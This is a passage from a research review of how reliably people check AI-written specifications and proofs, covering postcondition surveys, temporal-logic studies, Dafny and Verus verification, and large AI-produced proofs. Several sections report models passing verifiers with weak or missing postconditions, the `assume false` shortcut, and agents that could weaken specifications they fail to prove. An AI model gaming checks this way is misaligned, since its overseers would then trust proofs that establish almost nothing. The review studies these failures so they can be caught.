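| Judged correctly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Mean time for a correct judgement | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
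| Mean time for a mistaken judgement | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants approved 74% of the right postconditions and 51% of the wrong ones. Without reading the postconditions, they would have approved both at the same rate, so reading them made a difference of 23 percentage points. The odds of a correct judgement were 2.94 times as high for right postconditions as for wrong ones. Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they approved or rejected a postcondition and whether it was right or wrong, so their confidence could not be used to identify mistaken judgements.

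The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. With the variables renamed, the wrong postcondition was:

```python
assert result == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and result.count(v) == 1])
```

For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the correct result is [1]. The expression in brackets keeps both 1s from the first list and gives [1,1], so the assertion fails on the correct result, [1]. Only 10% of participants noticed an error.

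The right postcondition for the same function, which 92% approved, requires the result to be sorted, have no repeats, and contain only elements that are in both lists. It accepts an empty list as the result for any input, the same gap experts overlooked in GPT-4's one-way specification. Kaufman and colleagues count it as right because they test only for soundness. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well people notice conditions that demand too much or the wrong thing, not how well they notice missing conditions.

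The completeness ratings provide some evidence on that. For correct postconditions, the ratings tended to rise with the share of faulty programs each postcondition had caught in the earlier work, but the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement.

The comments didn't help overall, even when they matched the postcondition exactly. People with an exact comment took about 20 seconds longer than people with none and were not significantly more accurate. People whose comment left something out were less accurate than people with no comment (54% versus 63%) but more confident (4.25 versus 3.99). Their drop in accuracy was statistically significant only relative to exact comments, and not strongly so (p = 0.037).

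Results also varied widely between functions. The average pattern reversed for a function that checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined into a balanced one, where 82% recognised the wrong postcondition but only 18% recognised the right one.

### How reviewers reached a verdict

Kaufman and colleagues then had ten more people think aloud while judging postconditions for five of the functions. They relied on five strategies, often several at once:

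- comparing each part of the postcondition with the matching part of the description or code
- following the logic of the postcondition from beginning to end
- working through an input and output that the postcondition accepts
- working through an input and output that it wrongly rejects
- going by whether it looked right

Comparing the description with the code part by part works well when the error is a missing part. One function checks for whole numbers, among other things, and people saw at once that its postcondition left out this requirement. The comparison works less well for the assertion about close numbers, where every phrase of the description has a counterpart in the code and the error is in what "two numbers" means.

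Looking for an input that breaks the postcondition would have exposed that error, but reviewers have little reason to look for one unless they already suspect a problem. Participants used such an input in 18 of the 29 cases in which they thought a postcondition was wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they used it to confirm a suspicion they already had.

Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, since people may fall back on it when a postcondition is hard. Overall, the group got 78% of its judgements right, whereas the survey results for the same five functions imply about 56% for the same mix of right and wrong postconditions. Having to explain each step to a listener may have made people more careful, but the group was small and all its items had exact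 comments.

### What such a review is worth

Suppose a model writes 100 assertions, of which 80 are right. That is close to the 77% that GPT-4 achieved with simple postconditions. If a reviewer is as accurate as the survey's participants and the team keeps what the reviewer approves, the result is:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Approved | 59 | 10 | 15% |
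| Rejected | 21 | 10 | 32% |

The review removes half of the wrong assertions but also 26% of the right ones, and two thirds of the assertions it rejects are right. The review takes nearly four hours at the survey's average of 134 seconds per question.

Discarding 21 right assertions to get rid of 10 wrong ones is worthwhile only if a wrong assertion does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good. This is harder to justify with a better model. If 95 of the 100 assertions are right, the review lowers the share of wrong ones from 5% to 3.5%, but discards ten right assertions for every wrong one. If only 50 are right, it discards about one right assertion for every two wrong ones and lowers the share from 50% to 41%.

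The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally accurate whatever the share of wrong assertions. Half the assertions in the survey were wrong. If only one in twenty is wrong, reviewers may pay less attention, or they may approve more readily and so discard fewer right ones. The calculation also assumes that the assertions resemble those in the survey, from which Kaufman and colleagues had removed trivial and very long ones. Finally, it assumes that a rejected assertion is discarded. A team could instead run rejected assertions on more examples, which would take some time but could save the 21 right ones.

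### Rules about behaviour over time

Postconditions describe a single result. For a robot or a protocol, the specification has to cover a sequence of events, and temporal logic does this with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can tell what such a specification permits. Participants saw the board for a simple game of capture the flag and a specification that limited how the blue team could move. They had to say whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could meet the specification. For example, a rule that a player must fetch the flag and bring it home is incomplete, in the terms used for postconditions, because it does not keep the player away from opponents and so permits a losing plan.

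The 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, judged 30 specifications each and got 45% right on average. Guessing randomly among the three answers would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

People tended to judge specifications valid. More than half of their answers were correct when the specification was valid, but fewer than half were when it permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues point out that studies from the 1990s had found the same bias. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that programmers may trust AI-generated assertions too readily, but the older results mean that this can't be the whole explanation.

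Participants saw specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better than the others and were very confident, but just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues had also reviewed 25 papers that said people can interpret temporal logic, and none had tested whether people can.

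A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people do better if they have to show their work. The player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent, and participants answered only "valid" or "invalid". One group gave an answer without drawing anything. Two other groups first had to draw routes that the specification permitted, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software also checked that each route obeyed the specification.

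Accuracy was 62% for people who just answered, 66% for those who drew routes and 67% for those who also got feedback. The differences were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. The analysis had about 15 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

The routes people drew suggest why drawing them helped so little. When the specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely than the others to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They had found three permitted routes that won and concluded that all permitted routes would win. One participant instead imagined a robot that wanted to be caught and checked whether the rules would stop it. The task requires this kind of search, because a single permitted route that loses shows that the specification is invalid. Unlike Siu and colleagues, Hurley and colleagues found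 no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications.

### Misreading the notation

Some of these mistakes may come from the notation itself. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students on an applied logic course and researchers with experience of temporal logic to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows how many answers were wrong.

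| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

People made roughly half as many errors when reading as when writing, which is a reason to let a model write the formula and have a person check it. But readers still got about one in five formulas wrong, even though the formulas were much shorter than a realistic specification.

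A common mistake involved "until". The formula "Red until Blue" requires the red light to stay on until the blue one comes on, and the blue one to come on eventually. Half of the first group of students and nine of the eleven in the other showed signs of overlooking the second requirement, as one might in ordinary English. A specification that a robot should "wait until the door opens" could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

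Another formula meant that whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next step and on again in the one after. Several people translated this as "the light blinks forever", but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect that people found one sequence that fitted and looked no further, much as Hurley's participants stopped at three winning routes. They think asking people for one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that violates it might have prevented the error.

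Earlier research on Z, a notation that describes software with sets and logic, had reached similar results. In *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) began a series of experiments to test whether people who know formal notation still reason with the shortcuts of everyday language. Vinter (1998) reported on the series in *Evaluating formal specifications*. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, computer scientists trained in Z often used these shortcuts. For instance, they treated a case as relevant because it shared a rule's terms, even when the rule did not apply to it. When a specification was about familiar things, they also tended to reason from what they already knew about them.

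In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) got better results from students who were taking a course on specification. According to Siu and colleagues, the students interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, implications ("if this, then that") 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. People in the survey by Kaufman and colleagues also did somewhat worse on assertions with implications, though that analysis was exploratory and the result was borderline. Difficulty with implications matters for reviewers because models often write an implication in only one direction.

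### Specifications that seem clear

It is much easier to ask people how clear a specification is than to measure whether they understand it, and the two methods can give different results. Ma and colleagues had 17 graduate students, all trained in the specification language, rate specifications for 14 C functions without knowing where each came from. The specifications were written by people or generated by SpecSyn or one of three earlier tools (AutoSpec, Preguss and SpecGen). The table compares the ratings, from 1 to 5, with how much of the human-written specifications each tool covered in the main experiment with GPT-5.

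| Source | Human-written conditions covered | Helps understanding | Captures what the function should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 16% | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 31% | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 60% | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 76% | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| People | 100% by definition | 3.99 | 3.95 |

The students clearly noticed when a specification contained very little. But they rated SpecGen, SpecSyn and the human-written specifications about equally, even though SpecGen's specifications covered only 60% of the conditions and 83% of its conditions were correct, compared with 97% for SpecSyn. This is not conclusive, because every tool had produced something for the 14 functions, and the tools may have differed less on those. Ma and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that the specifications are meaningful to people. The ratings show that the students were satisfied, but nobody tested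 whether they would have noticed an error.

### One case or every case

To approve a condition correctly, a reviewer has to search for a permitted input that breaks it and be satisfied that there is none. To judge an example, the reviewer only has to work out one output. Approving an example takes the same work as rejecting it, whereas approving a condition is quicker than rejecting it. This fits the survey, in which people spent 26 seconds longer on the wrong postconditions they caught than on those they approved.

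Almost anyone could readily say whether [2.0, 2.0] contains two numbers less than 0.5 apart. Once a user has said that it does, a computer can run the assertion about close numbers on this example and find that it fails, without the user having to read the assertion. Similarly, Roy and Huang have users label sequences of events because people without formal training may be unable to judge a formula or construct a counterexample to it.

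Some evidence suggests that people are better at judging particular examples than general conditions. The 57 students in the study by Greenman and colleagues also had to say whether a particular sequence satisfied a formula. They misread the formula in 64 of 513 answers (12%), compared with errors in 23% of their translations. However, the two tasks used different formulas, and a guess at a yes/no question is right half the time. Programmers with TiCoder's tests gave the right verdict 84% of the time, and students answered 88.5% of Socrates's multiple-choice questions correctly, but these tasks were too different from the survey's to compare directly. None of these experiments gave the same people a general condition and a set of examples for the same function.

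Easy examples can still fail to reveal the error. A user could confirm dozens of lists with no repeated numbers, and the faulty assertion would be consistent with every answer.

The studies also did not test anyone on their own request, which is the situation that matters most here. The researchers supplied the intent as a description of a function, the rules of a game or an English sentence. The results therefore show how well people compare two statements, but not how well they recognise what they want.

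People might do better with their own requests. Someone who wants the function in order to find repeated measurements would think of equal numbers immediately. But people might also do worse, because they read into a formula what they meant to ask for or have not yet decided what they want. The participants in the survey by Kaufman and colleagues also had a program they could assume was right, an advantage most reviewers lack. Lack of motivation is probably not the main problem, since Siu's and Hurley's participants earned more for each correct answer.

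### What might help reviewers

Two experiments found that restating the formula in ordinary language, the most obvious aid, doesn't improve accuracy. Even a faithful restatement can hide the error. "Some two different numbers in the list are closer than the threshold" is a fair description of the faulty assertion, but most readers would take "different numbers" to include two separate entries with the same value. If the model's restatement leaves something out, the reviewer may become more confident and less accurate.

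Evidence that experience or training improves these judgments is mixed. In the survey by Kaufman and colleagues, neither development experience nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy. Hurley and colleagues found no effect of familiarity with formal methods, while Siu and colleagues found a modest one. In Vinter's experiments, years of practice with formal methods were the best predictor of correct interpretation. Short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly. A company could therefore perhaps find good reviewers among people with long experience, but is unlikely to produce them with a short course. Siu and colleagues suggest that auditors or lawyers, whose work involves finding ways around rules, might have more suitable training than logicians, but this appears to be untested.

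Engineers' opinions provide some support for counterexamples. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) involved 13 Bosch engineers who knew formal methods. They first saw the raw output of a tool that had found a conflict between specifications, then a version that named the violated requirement and highlighted the steps and values that had caused the conflict. Most said the second version helped them understand better and faster. But the study had no control group, everyone saw the versions in the same order, and the results are largely the engineers' own impressions.

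Such a tool also needs two formal statements that conflict. If the user's intent exists only in their head, the tool has nothing to compare the specification with. It can still generate cases that the specification only just accepts or rejects, such as two equal numbers or two numbers exactly 0.5 apart, for the user to judge. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people edge cases automatically, but have not tested this. It would address their participants' mistake of not looking for such cases themselves.

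The evidence that such examples expose errors comes from automated checks. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, they exposed faulty Dafny specifications, but no user had to judge the examples.

Siu and colleagues also suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that people cannot simply agree. Socrates's questions are the closest anyone has come to trying this, although they offer a choice of behaviours rather than formulas.

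A second reviewer helps only modestly. If the team in the earlier calculation kept only the assertions that two people approved independently, the share of wrong ones would fall from 15% to 11%, but the team would lose 45% of the right ones. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to miss the same errors. When nine out of ten programmers approve the faulty postcondition for common elements, a second reviewer will probably approve it too.

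A model makes different mistakes, so it could be more useful as the second reviewer. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex rejected 74% of its own faulty specifications, while the programmers in the survey rejected 49% of the wrong postconditions. The comparison is loose, because the specifications were different and any reviewer can catch more errors by rejecting more specifications. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that models judged some correct programs to be faulty when given the programs and their descriptions.

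A model's judgment can't replace the user's, but a model could search for inputs that might break an assertion, which people rarely do without being asked. For the assertion about close numbers, it might propose the list [2.0, 2.0], and the user would only have to say whether two equal numbers count as close.

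## What a proof adds once a specification has been agreed

Once the user has agreed to a specification, a verifier can check the program against it, so nobody has to read the code to find bugs. But the verifier checks only what the specification requires, and some programs pass because their specifications require almost nothing.

### How a verifier works

In Dafny, a function that returns the largest number in a list could look like this:

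```
method Maximum(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
{
  result := nums[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |nums|
    invariant result in nums
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> nums[i] <= result
  {
    if nums[k] > result { result := nums[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
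  }
}
```

`|nums|` is the length of the list. The `requires` line is the precondition that the list must not be empty. The `ensures` lines form the postcondition that the result must be in the list and no element may be larger. Together they determine the result for every non-empty list.

The program starts with the number at position 0 and compares it with the others in turn, keeping the larger each time. Dafny cannot try every list, and it does not know in advance how often the loop will run. It therefore needs loop invariants, conditions that are true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The variable `k` counts the elements the program has looked at, and the last invariant states that none of these is larger than the result so far. Dafny can then divide the proof into small parts:

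| Part of the proof | What Dafny assumes | What Dafny has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | The list is not empty | `nums[0]` exists, and the invariants hold when `k` is 1 |
| One pass | The invariants hold, and some elements are left | `nums[k]` exists, and the invariants hold again after the pass |
| After the loop | The invariants hold, and no elements are left | The postcondition holds |
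| Stopping | Some elements are left | Each pass leaves fewer of them |

For [5,3,7], the result is 5 after one element, still 5 after two, and 7 after three. The same proof works for a list of a million numbers, because the argument about one pass applies to every pass.

Dafny translates each part into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, which searches for values that satisfy the assumptions but violate the conclusion. The proof succeeds if the solver rules out such values. Suppose someone types `<` instead of `>` in the `if` line. With a result of 5 so far and 7 as the next element, the program would keep 5. The last invariant would then be false, and Dafny would report an error. But a failed proof doesn't always mean that the program has a bug. Dafny would also report an error if the program were right but the last invariant were missing, because it would then have no information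 about the earlier elements when the loop ends.

Verus works in much the same way for programs in Rust. According to Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust*, programmers write the specifications and proofs in Rust too. In Lean and Rocq, a person or a model writes more of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

Proofs from all these tools depend on some assumptions. Dafny checks that other verified code never calls `Maximum` with an empty list, but it cannot stop an ordinary Python program from doing so. The proof also relies on the verifier, the compiler and the hardware working correctly. A program can also contain its own assumptions. If a model writes `assume false`, the verifier will accept any conclusion after that line, because everything follows from a contradiction. Anyone who relies on a model's proof has to search it for such shortcuts,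 which a simple script can do.

### Passing the check with almost nothing to prove

If someone deletes both `ensures` lines from `Maximum`, Dafny will accept any program that stops and never reads outside the list, whatever number it returns. A weak postcondition hardly improves matters:

```
method Maximum(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For [5,3,7] this returns 0, which is at least zero, so Dafny accepts the program. The condition is also wrong for lists of negative numbers. The largest number in [−5,−3] is −3, so Dafny would reject the correct program unless the precondition excluded such lists.

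Vempaty and colleagues use a similar example to argue that "verified" can mean three different things:

1. The verifier accepts the program.
2. The program's postcondition refers to the separate specification.
3. That specification matches the request.

The middle level applies to systems that keep the specification in its own file. The file might define a condition, `MaxCorrect`, that describes the right answer precisely. If the program's postcondition never mentions `MaxCorrect`, the verifier never checks the program against it. A script can look for the name in less than a hundredth of a second.

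To measure the difference between acceptance and reference, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025. A model writes a program in Dafny and revises it until the verifier accepts it. Dafny then translates the program into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in three collections.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
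| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that refer to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The likely reason is that the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original paper, contained an example function with no postcondition, followed by a few expected outputs. Dafny assumes such outputs are correct during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. The 99.1% acceptance rate therefore shows that nearly all the programs stop and avoid certain errors, not that they return the right results. On a more thorough set of HumanEval tests, only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed.

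A missing reference does not prove that a postcondition is empty. The long version of `Maximum` above would fail the check because it states its full postcondition directly instead of naming a separate condition. Conversely, a program would pass if it referred to a condition called `MaxCorrect` that was always true. This matters little for the HumanEval result, since only 3.4% of the accepted programs had a postcondition without a reference.

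Programs with a postcondition also passed the tests less often than programs without one, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval and 6.5 and 9.4 points on the other collections. The model may have written postconditions mainly for harder problems, and only 86 HumanEval programs had one, so these gaps don't show that writing postconditions makes programs worse.

### Programs that pass the proof and fail the tests

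Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. One agent writes the specification, another writes the program and a third writes the proof, and Dafny translates the result into Rust. They counted a program as fully verified only if every component passed.

| | MBPP in Rust | LeetCode part of VeriContest |
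|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A specification that permits wrong results could explain such failures, but so could an error in the translation into Rust, a fault in the code that connects the program to the tests, or a mistake in the tests. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures had each cause. They were also evaluating their own system, with a single model.

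Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's checks on their specifications, which include Post2Exe's test for weak postconditions. Some of the rest may have failed only because their preconditions did not match the problem's exact limits. But many of these programs were proved against a specification that differed from what the benchmark required, even though the code passed the hidden tests.

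### How well models write proofs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, measured how well models write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, a task they call vericoding. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications. On most of the tasks, nine models each had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks solved by at least one model | Tasks solved by the best single model |
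|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The middle column gives the figures from the paper's abstract, but someone using only one model would have got the results in the right column. The sets of tasks also differed somewhat between languages. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus was harder than Dafny partly because Rust's integers have a maximum size, so the model also has to prove that no calculation exceeds it. In the models' training data, Lean was probably used mostly for mathematics, not for programs.

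Adding natural-language descriptions to some of the tasks did not significantly improve results. This makes sense because the verifier checks the program only against the formal specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original, so roughly a quarter of the sampled solutions solved a different problem from the one intended. In Dafny, the models wrote trivial programs that validly satisfied the weak specifications.

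These scores are from September 2025, and models have improved a lot since, as Claude Opus 5.5's proofs for VeriContest show. Models can also handle much larger proofs. *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) concerns the part of the Rust compiler that prevents programs from misusing memory. The researchers worked out the proof on paper, in about 100 pages, and wrote all the definitions and theorem statements themselves. The paper reports that GPT-6 Astra then took about two weeks to turn this into proofs that Rocq could check.

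### What Anthropic proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says they total about 180 million lines of Rocq.

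The libraries already had fuzz tests, which call a library with large numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement about every input under 64 MB: the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They chose this general property and the conditions under which it had to hold, while the choice of functions and assertions came from the people who wrote the fuzz tests.

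A library can have this property and still do the wrong thing. If an image library turned every photo upside down, the proof would still succeed unless an assertion in the fuzz test checked the picture. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so a proof that a program never crashes may not exclude them.

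The proofs also apply to a model of a computer, in which each program runs as a single thread on Linux with a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory. Because the proofs are about compiled code, a compiler error cannot invalidate them. But most computers have other processors and run differently compiled versions of the libraries, which the proofs do not cover. OpenNET adds that the proofs do not address problems with multithreading, libraries loaded while a program runs, or faulty hardware.

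The property is still useful because attackers often exploit memory errors. The work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overwrite memory. Claude wrote patches for bugs it found, so some proofs apply to a corrected version of the library.

Other parts of the project had more demanding specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard, which experts had agreed on long before. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The proof can't show that this description matches the standard interpreter, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge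 cases.

### What other large proofs leave out

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points out that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified". For example, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system, with about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Nobody has to read these lines, because Rocq checks them. The theorems establish that the kernel does not crash and that a few programs run correctly on it. They do not establish that every process keeps making progress, or that one process cannot read another's data. A kernel that stopped responding without crashing would still satisfy the no-crash condition.

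Google DeepMind's agents used Lean to verify the main cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal (Kohli and Chaudhuri, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents worked on a small program that uses Signal's code for two-person conversations, not on the whole library.

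A verified program can still have bugs in whatever its proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. This would also be true of a program that never compressed anything, so a useful specification has to include more. According to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two bugs outside the proof. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proof assumes is correct.

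Specifications written by experts can contain errors too. Symbolic Software (2026) reports two mistakes in the mathematical specification behind a verified implementation of ML-KEM, an encryption standard, and one in a proof that the documentation described as complete. The report is one side of a public dispute with Cryspen, the library's developer, which had written that the verified code had no known bugs.

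When a model writes both the specification and the proof, the result may be more useful for finding bugs than for showing that there are none. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 described existing code in Lean and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, consider the bugs real but point out that the proofs apply to the model's description of the code. If the description differs from the code, a theorem about the description may not be true of the code.

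One way to guard against this is to leave the specification to people. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to parts of a widely used decompression library. Agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions, but people had to approve every change to the specifications. Otherwise, an agent could have weakened a condition it failed to prove.

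### Where tools ask for the user's approval

These projects relied on experts or existing tests to define what the software should do. Tools for everyday programming have to get that definition from the user. They differ in what the user approves and in whether a machine can check code against it.

GitHub's Spec Kit starts with requirements in ordinary language. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) argues that if a team doesn't decide beforehand what it is building, the code becomes the specification by default, and code is a poor medium for negotiating requirements. The toolkit turns the requirements into a plan, a task list, and steps for validating the result (Microsoft, 2026). A team can correct a misreading in these documents before an agent writes any code. But the documents are prose, so the team depends on tests, reviewers or another model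 to detect when the agent departs from the plan.

Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, writes requirements in the form "when [event], the system shall [response]." This makes them more regular, but they are still natural-language sentences. Kiro can also turn them into property-based tests, which a machine can run, although the model may translate a requirement into the wrong property.

PDD Kit goes further by adding a proof. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents it as a prototype, developed with Microsoft Research and first published in November 2026. It works as follows:

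1. The team describes what it wants in ordinary language.
2. PDD Kit reads the existing code and asks questions on "decision cards". It records the answers in a document called the intent artifact, which also marks the parts that no proof will cover.
3. Two reviewers have to approve the plan.
4. PDD Kit translates what it can into a Verus specification. The rest becomes informal requirements.
5. An agent writes the code. Verus checks the proof, and tests check what a proof can't reach, such as an outside cryptography library.
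6. A language model looks for gaps, which go back to the coding agent. If parts of the specification contradict each other, the team has to decide between them.
7. The finished change comes with a record of which parts have a proof and which have only passed tests.

This order should help with some of the problems described earlier, because the team settles open questions before there is any code to copy mistakes from, and reviewers don't have to read formulas. GitHub Next also warns against what it calls "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and proves a property that rules out almost nothing.

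But the reviewers approve the intent document before PDD Kit produces the Verus specification, so they may never see an error in the translation. The search for gaps might catch it, although models also miss many faults in specifications. The experiments on how well programmers judge formulas don't show how well two reviewers would judge a document like this. GitHub Next's chart of where reviewers' time would go is illustrative and not based on measurements, so it isn't evidence that the method saves time.

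Even a faithful translation of a requirement can leave out a condition. GitHub Next gives the example "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is a digital pass to restricted functions. A direct translation would be another one-way implication, that if the program issues an admin token, the account must belong to an administrator. A program that never issues any tokens would satisfy it. Either a decision card asking whether every administrator should get a token or a test in which an administrator logs in and expects one would add the missing condition.

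## What developers' edits and rejections show about misread requests

All the methods described so far ask users what they want. Users also react to generated code without being asked, by rejecting it, editing it or rewording the request. Tools already record many of these reactions, with no extra effort from the user. But developers reject code for many reasons, and most are unrelated to how the model interpreted the request.

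Suppose a developer asks for a function that returns "the top three scores". Given 90, 90, 85 and 70, the model's program returns [90, 90, 85], but the developer wanted three distinct scores, [90, 85, 70]. This misreading could lead to any of the reactions below, but each reaction could also have other causes.

| Reaction | Other common causes |
|---|---|
| Rejecting a suggestion | The code has a bug, or it appeared while the developer was busy with something else |
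| Accepting code, then deleting it | The developer accepted it only to read it properly, or no longer needs it |
| Editing code | The developer is fixing a bug, or prefers other names or another layout |
| Prompting again | The developer has changed their mind or thought of a new requirement |
| Closing a pull request | Someone else has already done the work, or nobody had time to review it |

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

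Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, studied 2,047 users of the early GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Users accepted 27% of the suggestions. Ten minutes after acceptance, about half of the accepted suggestions were unchanged, and about three quarters were either unchanged or had changed by less than a third. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The day of the week itself had little effect, but people accepted fewer suggestions when they coded at a time that was unusual for them. So acceptance can vary for reasons unrelated to how well the model interprets requests.

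Counting acceptances also overstates success. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users of a tool for writing automation scripts accepted 65.9% of suggestions. The rate was 49.1% after excluding accepted suggestions that users later deleted or changed by half or more. But an edited suggestion can still be useful. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a rough template can help a developer more than a correct but obvious line.

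In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers using Copilot and had them label what they were doing at each moment. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of their time, more than any other activity. The programmers accepted 70–80% of the suggestions they were checking, but only 11% of those that appeared while they were writing instructions for Copilot. Many rejections were therefore probably due to bad timing.

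The programmers also accepted some suggestions without checking them first, for instance because they wanted to see the rest of the code. They later edited 53% of these, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting.

In January 2023, Liang, Yang and Myers asked developers why they gave up on generated code (*A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*, 2023). Of those who gave up on code, 43% said they often did so because it did not perform the intended action, 34% because it did not meet their requirements, and only 12% because they didn't understand it. Each of the first two reasons could describe a misread request or a bug.

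### Pull requests written by agents

Coding agents submit whole changes for review as pull requests, and GitHub records what happens to them. *AIDev* (2026) is a dataset of 932,791 of these pull requests. Most studies use the 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), which Duma and colleagues also searched for recorded reviews. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 33,596 the projects had merged.

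| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% |
| All | 33,596 | 71% |

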